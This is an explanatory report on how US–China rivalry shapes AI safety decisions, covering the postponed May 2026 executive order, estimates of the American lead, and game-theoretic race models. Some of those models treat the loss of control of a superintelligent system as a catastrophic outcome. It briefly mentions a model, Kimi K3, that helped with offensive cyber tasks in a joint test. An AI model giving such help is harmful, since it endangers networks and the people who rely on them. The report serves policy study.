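# How competition between states affects AI safety, and how its harms can be measured

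## What is interstate competition in AI, and how can it reach safety decisions?

Interstate competition in AI, or interstate rivalry, is competition between governments for an economic, military or political lead in artificial intelligence. It differs from competition between the companies that build AI systems, but the two are often hard to separate in practice. On 21 May 2026, for example, President Trump was due to sign an executive order in Washington setting up a voluntary process for the government to review the most advanced AI models before their release. The White House called off the ceremony roughly three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying in, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. Trump gave the rivalry with China as his reason. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he would not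 do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026).

Alarm about AI's ability to find weaknesses in software prompted the order. In April the Treasury Secretary and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve had called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But the order also had commercial opponents. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, all spoke to Trump in the hours before he postponed it, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order cites need to compete with China* noted that Trump never specified which provisions he disliked. His statement therefore shows that a government used the rivalry to justify postponing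 a safety measure, but not how much the rivalry weighed in the decision.

He has made much the same argument since. In November he told CBS that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he rejected "globalist regulation" of AI in any form, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

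Safety testing and safety standards were at stake in May. Safety testing means checking an AI system for dangerous abilities or failures before or during its use. Either the developer or an outsider can do it. A safety standard is a common rule or method for deciding what counts as safe enough and how to test it. Standards can be voluntary or required by law.

### Who competes, and for what

According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the main competitors are the United States and China, which are competing for economic productivity, military leadership and global influence. The United States has 74% of the world's computing capacity, according to a White House estimate cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, against China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s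 AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That ratio of 23 to 1 probably overstates the difference in resources because, as CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* points out, it leaves out China's state guidance funds. China is strong in models that anyone can download. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models.

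Other governments play smaller roles. France, and through it the European Union, has a fairly important developer, Mistral, and the EU has its own AI law. Britain shares Google DeepMind with the United States and runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Kumari worries that countries outside the contest will have little say over the rules if Washington and Beijing set the pace.

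### How close the two countries are

A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of its nearest competitor, in capability or in time. Estimates of the American lead vary considerably depending on who measures it. Published figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the research institute Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British institute AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

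| Publisher | What it measures | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | People's votes between the answers of competing models | 39 points (2.7%) |
| Epoch AI, models from 2023 to 2025 | An index that combines many benchmarks | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics tasks | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks only; downloadable models against closed ones | 4 to 7 months |

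Stanford HAI's figure comes from Arena, a public leaderboard with a scoring system modelled on chess ratings. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, and Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". The percentage is not very informative because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. Arena's scores also reflect which answers people prefer, which may have little to do with whether a model can break into a network. Stanford HAI cites an analysis suggesting that developers can raise their standing by adapting models to the platform.

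CAISI's method assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and compared the best American and Chinese models over time. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the American model's odds were roughly twelve times as high.

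DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied a lag of only about two months. There are good reasons to prefer CAISI's number. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some of them are not public, so developers have less opportunity to train on the questions. But CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, answered informally to a White House office. That was months after the DeepSeek evaluation, but it is relevant to interpreting later ones.

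AISI's narrower comparison sets open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, against closed models, which users reach only through the developer. It does not strictly compare countries, but the two open models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese, and the closed models they matched are American. AISI tested the models on 70 short cyber tasks and on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open models had lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns against applying the result to other abilities. A later joint British and American test found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

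By the autumn of 2026, observers disagreed about whether the gap was narrowing or widening. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3% on another benchmark, LiveBench, as The Business Times reported. Within two months, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* described a Chinese lag of six to seven months, based on an Epoch comparison, that might grow to nine. A small difference in scores is compatible with a lag of several months, because a few points on a test may take months to gain. Most of the evidence fits a lead of four to eight months on hard tasks. All of it comes from models that testers could obtain, so it is weak evidence about what companies hold back or what armed forces use.

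### Rival states and rival firms

Companies built the leading models in all of these comparisons, and companies have their own reasons to hurry, apart from any competition between states. On Arena in March 2026, Anthropic was first with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The three companies behind Anthropic were all American, and all were closer to it than any Chinese developer was. If Anthropic had cut a test short that month to stay ahead, fear of losing customers to xAI or Google would have been enough to explain it. Evidence that companies hurry is therefore evidence of commercial competition, unless it can be linked to a government.

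A race is a competition in which arriving first is valued for itself, so each side gains from speed. The incentive to hurry depends on the winner's advantage, meaning how much better it is to come first than second. Trump evidently thinks this advantage is very large. Kumari quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Plenty of competition is not a race in this sense. For example, two countries selling AI services abroad may both do well, and the one that arrives later may do so at lower cost.

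An arms race is a military build-up in which each side responds to the other's. People disagree about whether the term fits military AI. An arms race can begin without hostile intent through a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. For example, a government might develop AI tools to find security flaws in its own networks. The same tools can find flaws in a neighbour's networks, so the neighbour, unsure how they will be used, builds similar tools.

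Rivals may also face a shared hazard, where one competitor's unsafe system can harm all of them. Each competitor then bears only part of the risk it creates. Open-weight models with weak safeguards are a plausible example, since criminals anywhere can download them and attack targets in any country, including the one where the model was made.

### From governments to developers

Firms build most AI models, so rivalry between states can affect safety mainly by influencing how firms test or release them. It can reach firms through six main channels.

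- Regulation: with a rival's progress in mind, a government can lighten or tighten the duties it places on developers, such as a duty to test before release. The order of May 2026 belongs here, even though compliance would have been voluntary.
- Procurement: governments, and armed forces in particular, buy AI systems. Their contracts can specify what a system must do, how soon it must be ready and which tests it has to pass.
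- Subsidies: grants, cheap credit and state investment lower a developer's costs, and the state may attach conditions to the money. China's guidance funds work through investment.
- Export controls: these govern which chips, equipment and services foreign developers can obtain. In November 2026 the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reported, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push in Congress for stricter rules.
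- Secrecy rules: a government can limit whom a developer may show a model to, or tell about a flaw in it. An informal request may have the same result as a rule.
- Appeals to national interest: these need no legal force. Officials can tell developers that delay would help the rival, and developers can say the same to officials.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates the last of these. He argues for pacing AI development so that safeguards can keep up, but he would limit the slowdown to the size of the American lead. In Kumari's account of his position, a longer slowdown could let Chinese projects move ahead and create a serious national security risk. The measured gap therefore determines how long he thinks American firms can slow down.

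### Three kinds of harm

A harm is damage that has occurred, while a risk combines the chance of damage with its size. Much of the concern about AI rivalry is about risks, which are harder to measure than harms such as lost exports.

A loss of safety is an increase in the harm or risk from AI systems because people test or control them less well. Kimi K3 is an example of weak control, since its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations in the joint British and American test. If a developer left safeguards that weak to release a model before a foreign rival, the added danger would be a loss of safety from rivalry. The test result does not indicate that Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, did this.

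Economic harm is lost income, output, trade or property. Tom's Hardware reported that after the United States tightened its rules on renting out chips, the Chinese developer Zhipu delayed its releases because it lacked computing power, while data centres elsewhere in Asia had unused capacity.

Informational harm is damage to what people or governments can know, caused by deception, manipulation or withholding information. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release, then reversed itself. To the extent that developers complied, the British government knew less about those models than it would have.

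The loss attributable to rivalry between states is the expected harm with that rivalry minus the expected harm without it. For the May order, this means asking what the president would have done if the United States had no Chinese competitor but Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had still called him. He might well have postponed the order anyway.

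## Why would competitors accept less safety than they want?

A developer or government may want every advanced AI system to be safe and still cut testing to protect a lead, because it prefers coming first with a riskier system to coming second. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains how this can leave everyone worse off. Most of the models below look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that can be bad for every player, but from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

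The players in these models are firms or unspecified "teams". Other models cover states, but they start from much the same trade-off between safety and speed.

### A front-runner with a rival close behind

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its speed without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

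In this model, a team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, a team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. The winner's advantage is therefore e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0.4, for example, a competitor regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the front-runner has a lead of D over the next team. If the front-runner chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning that way gives the laggard an expected payoff of just under s − D. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s, because the front-runner's system works with probability s and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

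s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ D/e.

The front-runner wants to be as safe as it can be without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of s = D/e, or full safety if its lead D is at least e.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.8, the front-runner's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05. That would be worth just under 0.05 to it, slightly less than the 0.05 (0.2 × 0.25) it gets by staying behind. If e falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, the front-runner's safety doubles to 0.5.

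Both teams would do better if both were fully safe. At e = 0.8, the front-runner would still win, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.25, and the laggard would get 0.2 instead of 0.05. But the laggard could then lower its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect a payoff of almost 0.8. The front-runner would cut its safety slightly to get back in front, and the laggard would undercut it again. Each cut raises the expected payoff of the team that makes it, given the other team's latest choice, so the cuts would continue until the front-runner's safety reached 0.25.

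More competitors raise the average chance of disaster in this version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), so the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) as long as μ is smaller than e. If μ is 0.6 and e is 0.8, the chance is 75% for two teams and 87.5% for five. These results assume that the teams know each other's capabilities, and the danger changes when they do not.

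The lead in this formula, D, is measured by how much safety the front-runner could add before its rival caught up, rather than in months. If a developer is six months ahead and full safety would delay it by 12 months, D is 0.5, and at e = 0.8 its safety would be 0.625. Neither the 12 months nor the 0.8 is a measured value, so predicting safety from the published estimates of the American lead requires further assumptions.

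The model also assumes that the slightest difference in score decides the winner for certain, so if two teams are equally capable (D is 0), the front-runner takes no precautions at all. In practice, skipping a week of testing might improve a developer's chances only a little, which would weaken the temptation to skip it. The model's teams choose only once, and they cannot negotiate or check on each other.

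Policy could change e in this formula. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which firms commit in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and firms regard those donations as a fraction w as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies e by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw). With half the prize pledged and w = 0.4, an e of 0.8 becomes 0.5. The front-runner with a lead of 0.2 would then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.25. But the commitment may not be credible, because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. This seems an even bigger problem between governments, which have no court above them that could reliably enforce such a promise.

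### A choice in every round

AI competitors make many safety decisions over several years and can react to each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race of W rounds. In each round, every player chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs c and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development costs nothing and moves at a higher speed s. Players split an income b each round in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize B. A player that is unsafe in every round has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains, and one that is unsafe in half the rounds has a probability of p/2.

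Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy strategies that earn more, instead of calculating an equilibrium. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round, and two thresholds describe the outcome. One is the risk of a setback above which a pair of players is better off if both develop safely. The two players split the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but an unsafe pair finishes s times as fast, so each member earns s times as much per round if it avoids a setback. If p is the probability of a setback, safe development is better for the pair when 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the threshold is 33%.

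Safe play spreads when it earns more than unsafe play. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one. The unsafe player finishes s times as fast, but has a probability p of losing its gains in a disaster. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, safe play earns more when 1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s). When s = 1.5, p must exceed about 78%.

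When the risk is between 33% and 78%, the players would all earn more if they were all safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. Above 78%, the danger is enough to keep players careful without rules. Below 33%, unsafe development earns the players more, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm there. That conclusion is limited because "social welfare" in their model is the players' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the race who might be hurt by an unsafe system.

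With five competitors instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because a single unsafe player is enough to beat all the safe ones. In a very long race of a million rounds, however, the prize adds little to each round's income, and safe strategies dominate unless the risk is small. Players in such a race may even be so careful that they reduce their own earnings. Believing that the decisive moment is near should therefore make competitors less careful.

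It is unclear how well a population of imitators represents a contest between two large countries and a few smaller ones. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, tested the effect of the pattern of contacts by placing the players on networks. Unsafe play fell considerably when a few players had many more connections than the rest, but the results barely changed when every player had the same number of neighbours. The thresholds of 33% and 78% therefore depend on the pattern of contacts even within this family of models, although the conflict between individual and collective interest remains.

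### Who suffers when something goes wrong

In the main version of Han and colleagues' game, only the developer bears the risk it takes. The models don't support the idea that a shared hazard would make everyone more careful, even though a disaster would then hurt more players.

Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a safe player loses some or all of its earnings when its unsafe opponent has a setback. This made little difference in short races, where the safe player had already lost the prize and had little left to lose. In long races, sharing the risk increased unsafe play, because playing safe gave a player less protection. With no monitoring and their standard values for income and costs, players who start safe and then copy their opponent hold out against unsafe ones when the risk of a setback exceeds 25%, if it falls only on the unsafe player, or 50% if it is fully shared.

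A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a similar result. In their model, a disaster ruins everyone. If it instead hurt only the winner, and the loser received 1 − e either way, the laggard would stay behind as long as s − D ≤ 1 − e. The front-runner could then choose a safety level as high as D + 1 − e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With D, the lead, at 0.2 and e at 0.8, that level is 0.4, compared with 0.25 when the hazard is shared. The front-runner can be safer because staying behind no longer exposes the laggard to the front-runner's disaster.

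However, Han and colleagues' game leaves out part of the shared risk. Two unsafe developers would probably endanger each other as well as themselves, but when both players in the game are unsafe, each faces only its own probability of a setback, even in the version with fully shared risk.

### Separating the prize from the shared hazard

In these models, competitors may go too fast because they want the prize for coming first and because they bear only part of the danger they create. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much each reason contributes. The distinction matters for policy because sharing the prize would address the first, while making developers liable for damage would address the second.

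Gan models three AI companies in one country during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

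Delay is useful in the model because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay would have to remove for a company to accept it. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period.

- Under a common rule that binds all three companies, a month of delay only postpones their profits. That costs 0.25% a month, so the rule should allow another month whenever it removes at least that much hazard.
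- A racing company counts only a third of the hazard that its own delay would remove, because the other two-thirds would fall on its rivals. This alone triples the requirement to 0.75%.
- Delay also reduces a racing company's chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. The company therefore accepts a month of delay only if it removes about 8.3%, which is 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

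Gan then calculates what happens with both incentives in place, with either one removed, and under a common rule. The table's 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and Gan reports the other figures directly.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
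| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the reward for speed first achieves 63 of those points, or 91% of the reduction. If companies first have to consider all the danger they create, removing the reward for speed achieves only 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the two incentives reinforce each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger is more easily tempted by the reward for speed. Averaged over both orders, that reward accounts for about 65% of the reduction.

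These numbers need a lot of caution. The 18 months and the 75% in the first row are judgments, not results, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability, and sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces this share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the assumed share the other incentives can't explain. Gan acknowledges this and calls the numbers illustrative.

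The decomposition depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, and the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%. Bearing only part of the hazard then matters more than the prize. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest fits the assumed racing speed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates below that limit, at 5 to 10%. The survey estimates should be lower than the model's figure, because only the model assumes a full-speed takeoff. Even so, someone who agrees with the typical researcher has little reason to rely on the 65%.

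The difference between 18 and 69 months also depends on an unusually strict rule, which would require the companies to stop almost all capability research for years. If they could delay by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. The common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff, not the welfare of society, which might be better served by a faster or slower pace.

Spending more on safety reduces the risk less if companies remain free to choose their speed. In the baseline, each company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. Raising every company's share to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because the companies respond by spending more on capability too. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the chance is 4.1%. For similar reasons, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on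 audits and controls that six companies signed in September 2026.

### What one competitor can do alone

If one of Gan's three companies slows to the pace of the common rule and the other two remain free to choose, those two also slow down somewhat, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, rather than speeding up to exploit its restraint. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A milder restriction, to 10% of computing power, gives a similar proportion, 30%. Unilateral restraint therefore helps in this model, but most of the danger remains.

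Gan finds that open publication is an alternative to a common rule. If every company published its capability research immediately, no company could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance the frontier for everyone, and the companies would have the same reasons to slow down as under a common rule. This requires complete and immediate publication, because delays or private research would restore some of the head start.

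Rivalry between states makes the proposal harder to apply. Gan notes that foreign rivals could read the published findings too, but leaves this out of the model. A government that feared losing its lead might well forbid the publication that would slow its own companies. If it did, competition between states would strengthen competition between firms, even though no government had told them to cut safety tests.

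### More competitors, or more danger

In Gan's model, companies race harder when there are more of them. Two companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four companies, the share rises to 95% and the chance to 81%. In this comparison, Gan holds total danger fixed at any given pace, so an extra company doesn't add danger by itself. If each new company brings its own danger instead, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one to five companies.

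*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds, according to Gan, that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more competitors shifts those resources toward speed. In Gan's model, each company has its own computing power, so another company adds resources to the industry. The fixed pool is closer to the choice between merging a country's AI projects and keeping them separate, while Gan's version is closer to a new developer entering the market. In both models, as in the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors mean more risk. The agreement gives this result some support because the models are built differently, although none of them uses data on how developers behave.

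Gan also assumes that each company picks one pace and keeps to it. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms can change speed or pause at any moment. A safety threshold rises as safety research advances. When the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research advances quickly, when exceeding the threshold is very dangerous, and when the firms care more about future profits. In Gan's summary, the firms can keep racing permanently if the risk is low but not if it is high.

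In Han and colleagues' game, too, players become careful without regulation once the risk is high enough. Competitors may therefore race because they think the danger is small, not because they are willing to accept a large one. If so, evidence that the danger is large could slow them down even if their rivalry stayed the same. But they would have to believe the evidence, and a competitor that is behind has a motive to doubt it.

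### Do people behave this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of the race game on pairs of people recruited online, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which advanced them by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5. They could see each other's previous choice and position. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

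Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied. Unsafe play also paid more in each round. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. For someone who had played unsafe in every round, the probability of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It was proportionally lower for someone who had played unsafe less often. One player's setback never hurt the other.

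Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%.

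The maximum risk may have mattered little because players did not need to take much of it to win. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the game, a player who plays unsafe just once against an opponent who always plays safe can win the whole prize. That one round carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. Constant unsafe play is far less rewarding. Two players who always play unsafe at the 90% level can expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each if both always play safe.

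The 10% group played unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the table of frequencies shows it clearly.) Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the earlier results and recruited it separately. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that account for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the risk levels are not statistically significant.

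The findings in the paper's title are exploratory, meaning that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the registered predictions had failed. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The coefficients are changes in log-odds, so a coefficient of 0.6 multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8.

| What might predict an unsafe choice | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
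| Opponent was unsafe in the previous round, without a control for the player's first choice | 0.640 | 0.001 |
| The same, with that control | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead, after both had played safe, without the control | −0.238 | 0.113 |
| The same, with that control | −0.296 | 0.048 |

The response to a rival's unsafe choice is the firmer finding. It appears in every version of the main regressions, and in the two shown here, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubles the odds of an unsafe choice in response. But in the type of statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han originally registered, the coefficient is only 0.282, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

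The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The effect is statistically significant by the usual threshold only when the analysis controls for the first choice, and then barely. It is also specific to situations in which both players had just played safe. For someone who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the coefficients add up to about +0.17 for each step ahead, so being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. Given how many combinations the analysis covers, the effect of position could easily be due to chance.

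Even the firmer finding may not be causal. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so the regressions can't isolate the effect of one unsafe move on the next. A more important limitation for studying rivalry is that no participants developed the technology alone, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have acted without competition.

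The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how governments behave. The participants were anonymous individuals who played for about 20 minutes for a few pounds, and they could not talk, make agreements or punish each other later. Governments decide through ministries, legislatures and advisers, often over years, and they can negotiate. Participants also saw whether their opponent had been unsafe, whereas a government often has to guess how thoroughly a foreign developer has tested a model. If people do respond to what a rival has just done, a government could neglect safety just because it wrongly believes its rival is doing so.

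## When do models predict that states race, and when that they hold back?

Models of competition between states all predict that governments race harder when coming second would be worse for them. They differ on whether the danger of a disaster restrains governments and whether a large lead makes the race safer. The models show which assumptions lead to a race, but none uses data on how governments have behaved, so they can't show which assumptions are true.

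### The laggard's choice

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes two states that compete to be first to use a powerful technology, such as a cyberweapon or a swarm of autonomous drones. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and has a fixed chance of rising one level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version its knowledge allows, or (from level 2) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The stronger version improves a state's chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At level 3 the technology is completely safe, so there would be no danger if both states waited until then.

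A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, the enmity between the states. Suppose that both states are at level 2 and intend to wait. Each has an even chance of losing the race, which lowers its expected payoff by e/2. If one state instead deploys the weaker version now, it ends the race with probability p, in victory or disaster, and causes a disaster with probability d. Deploying early raises its expected payoff by pe/2, because it is less likely to lose the race, and lowers it by d, because of the risk of disaster. The state therefore deploys early if pe > 2d. If p is 12% and d is 1%, it waits as long as e is below about 0.17.

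A state that is behind can deploy only one version of the technology, the one at the limit of its knowledge. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, this version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% for an equally capable version after the state has caught up. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology has little chance of winning, the laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up, and the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes. If enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win, the laggard deploys despite the risk, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues expect that Russia might cut safety to match a new American weapon, but that Britain would not.

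Making the technology safer can increase the danger in this model, because it encourages states to use versions they would otherwise have avoided. In an example with e at 0.3 and one state ahead, neither state uses its most capable version if the risk of disaster per attempt is above about 20%. If the risk is below about 17%, both use it at every stage. It follows from the example's numbers that cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Such reversals are less likely when enmity is high, because the states are already using their most dangerous versions. Stafford and colleagues look only at the safest equilibrium in each case, and real governments might not reach it.

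### What rivals know about each other

In that model, each state knows how far the other has progressed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study races in which competitors may not know this. The paper's 2022 draft compares three cases: no competitor knows any capability, including its own; each knows only its own; or each knows everyone's.

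When competitors' positions are public, those who are far apart compete less, while those who are close cut safety to get in front. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves the chance of winning. In a very decisive race, close competitors have a strong reason to cut safety, and public knowledge of positions is more dangerous than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues found the same in a model where the slightest advantage always wins. If luck matters more, cutting safety helps less, and competitors who know each other's positions become more careful unless they are nearly level. Competitors who don't know their rival's position keep taking risks, so public knowledge is often safer.

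An accurate estimate of the gap in AI between the United States and China could reduce or increase the danger, depending on whether a lead of a few months decides who wins.

The draft uses the Manhattan Project as an example. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States pressed on partly because it was unsure of Germany's progress. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, as they also note, so fear of Germany can't explain those later risks.

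### Four outcomes for two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. By superintelligence they mean AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. Their paper has not been through peer review. The result depends on four variables:

- Capability gap (Δ): how far the leader is ahead, with 0 meaning that the states are equal.
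- Winner's advantage (W): 0 if a safe second place is as good as first, and 1 if the winner takes everything.
- Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C): how bad a loss of control would be for both states, compared with a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ): how much luck affects the outcome. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins.

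Racing makes a state more likely to win, but Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. Pausing removes this risk. The 15% is their judgment, based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey they cite, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an outcome this bad at least a 10% chance.

Take two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 81.8%. If it wins, it gets 1 with a probability of 85% and loses C with a probability of 15%, so its expected payoff is

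0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.59, so beyond that point each state prefers to pause if the other pauses. In general, the threshold is

C = (W/r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × q − 1,

where r is the 15% risk and q is the chance that the rival wins if both pause.

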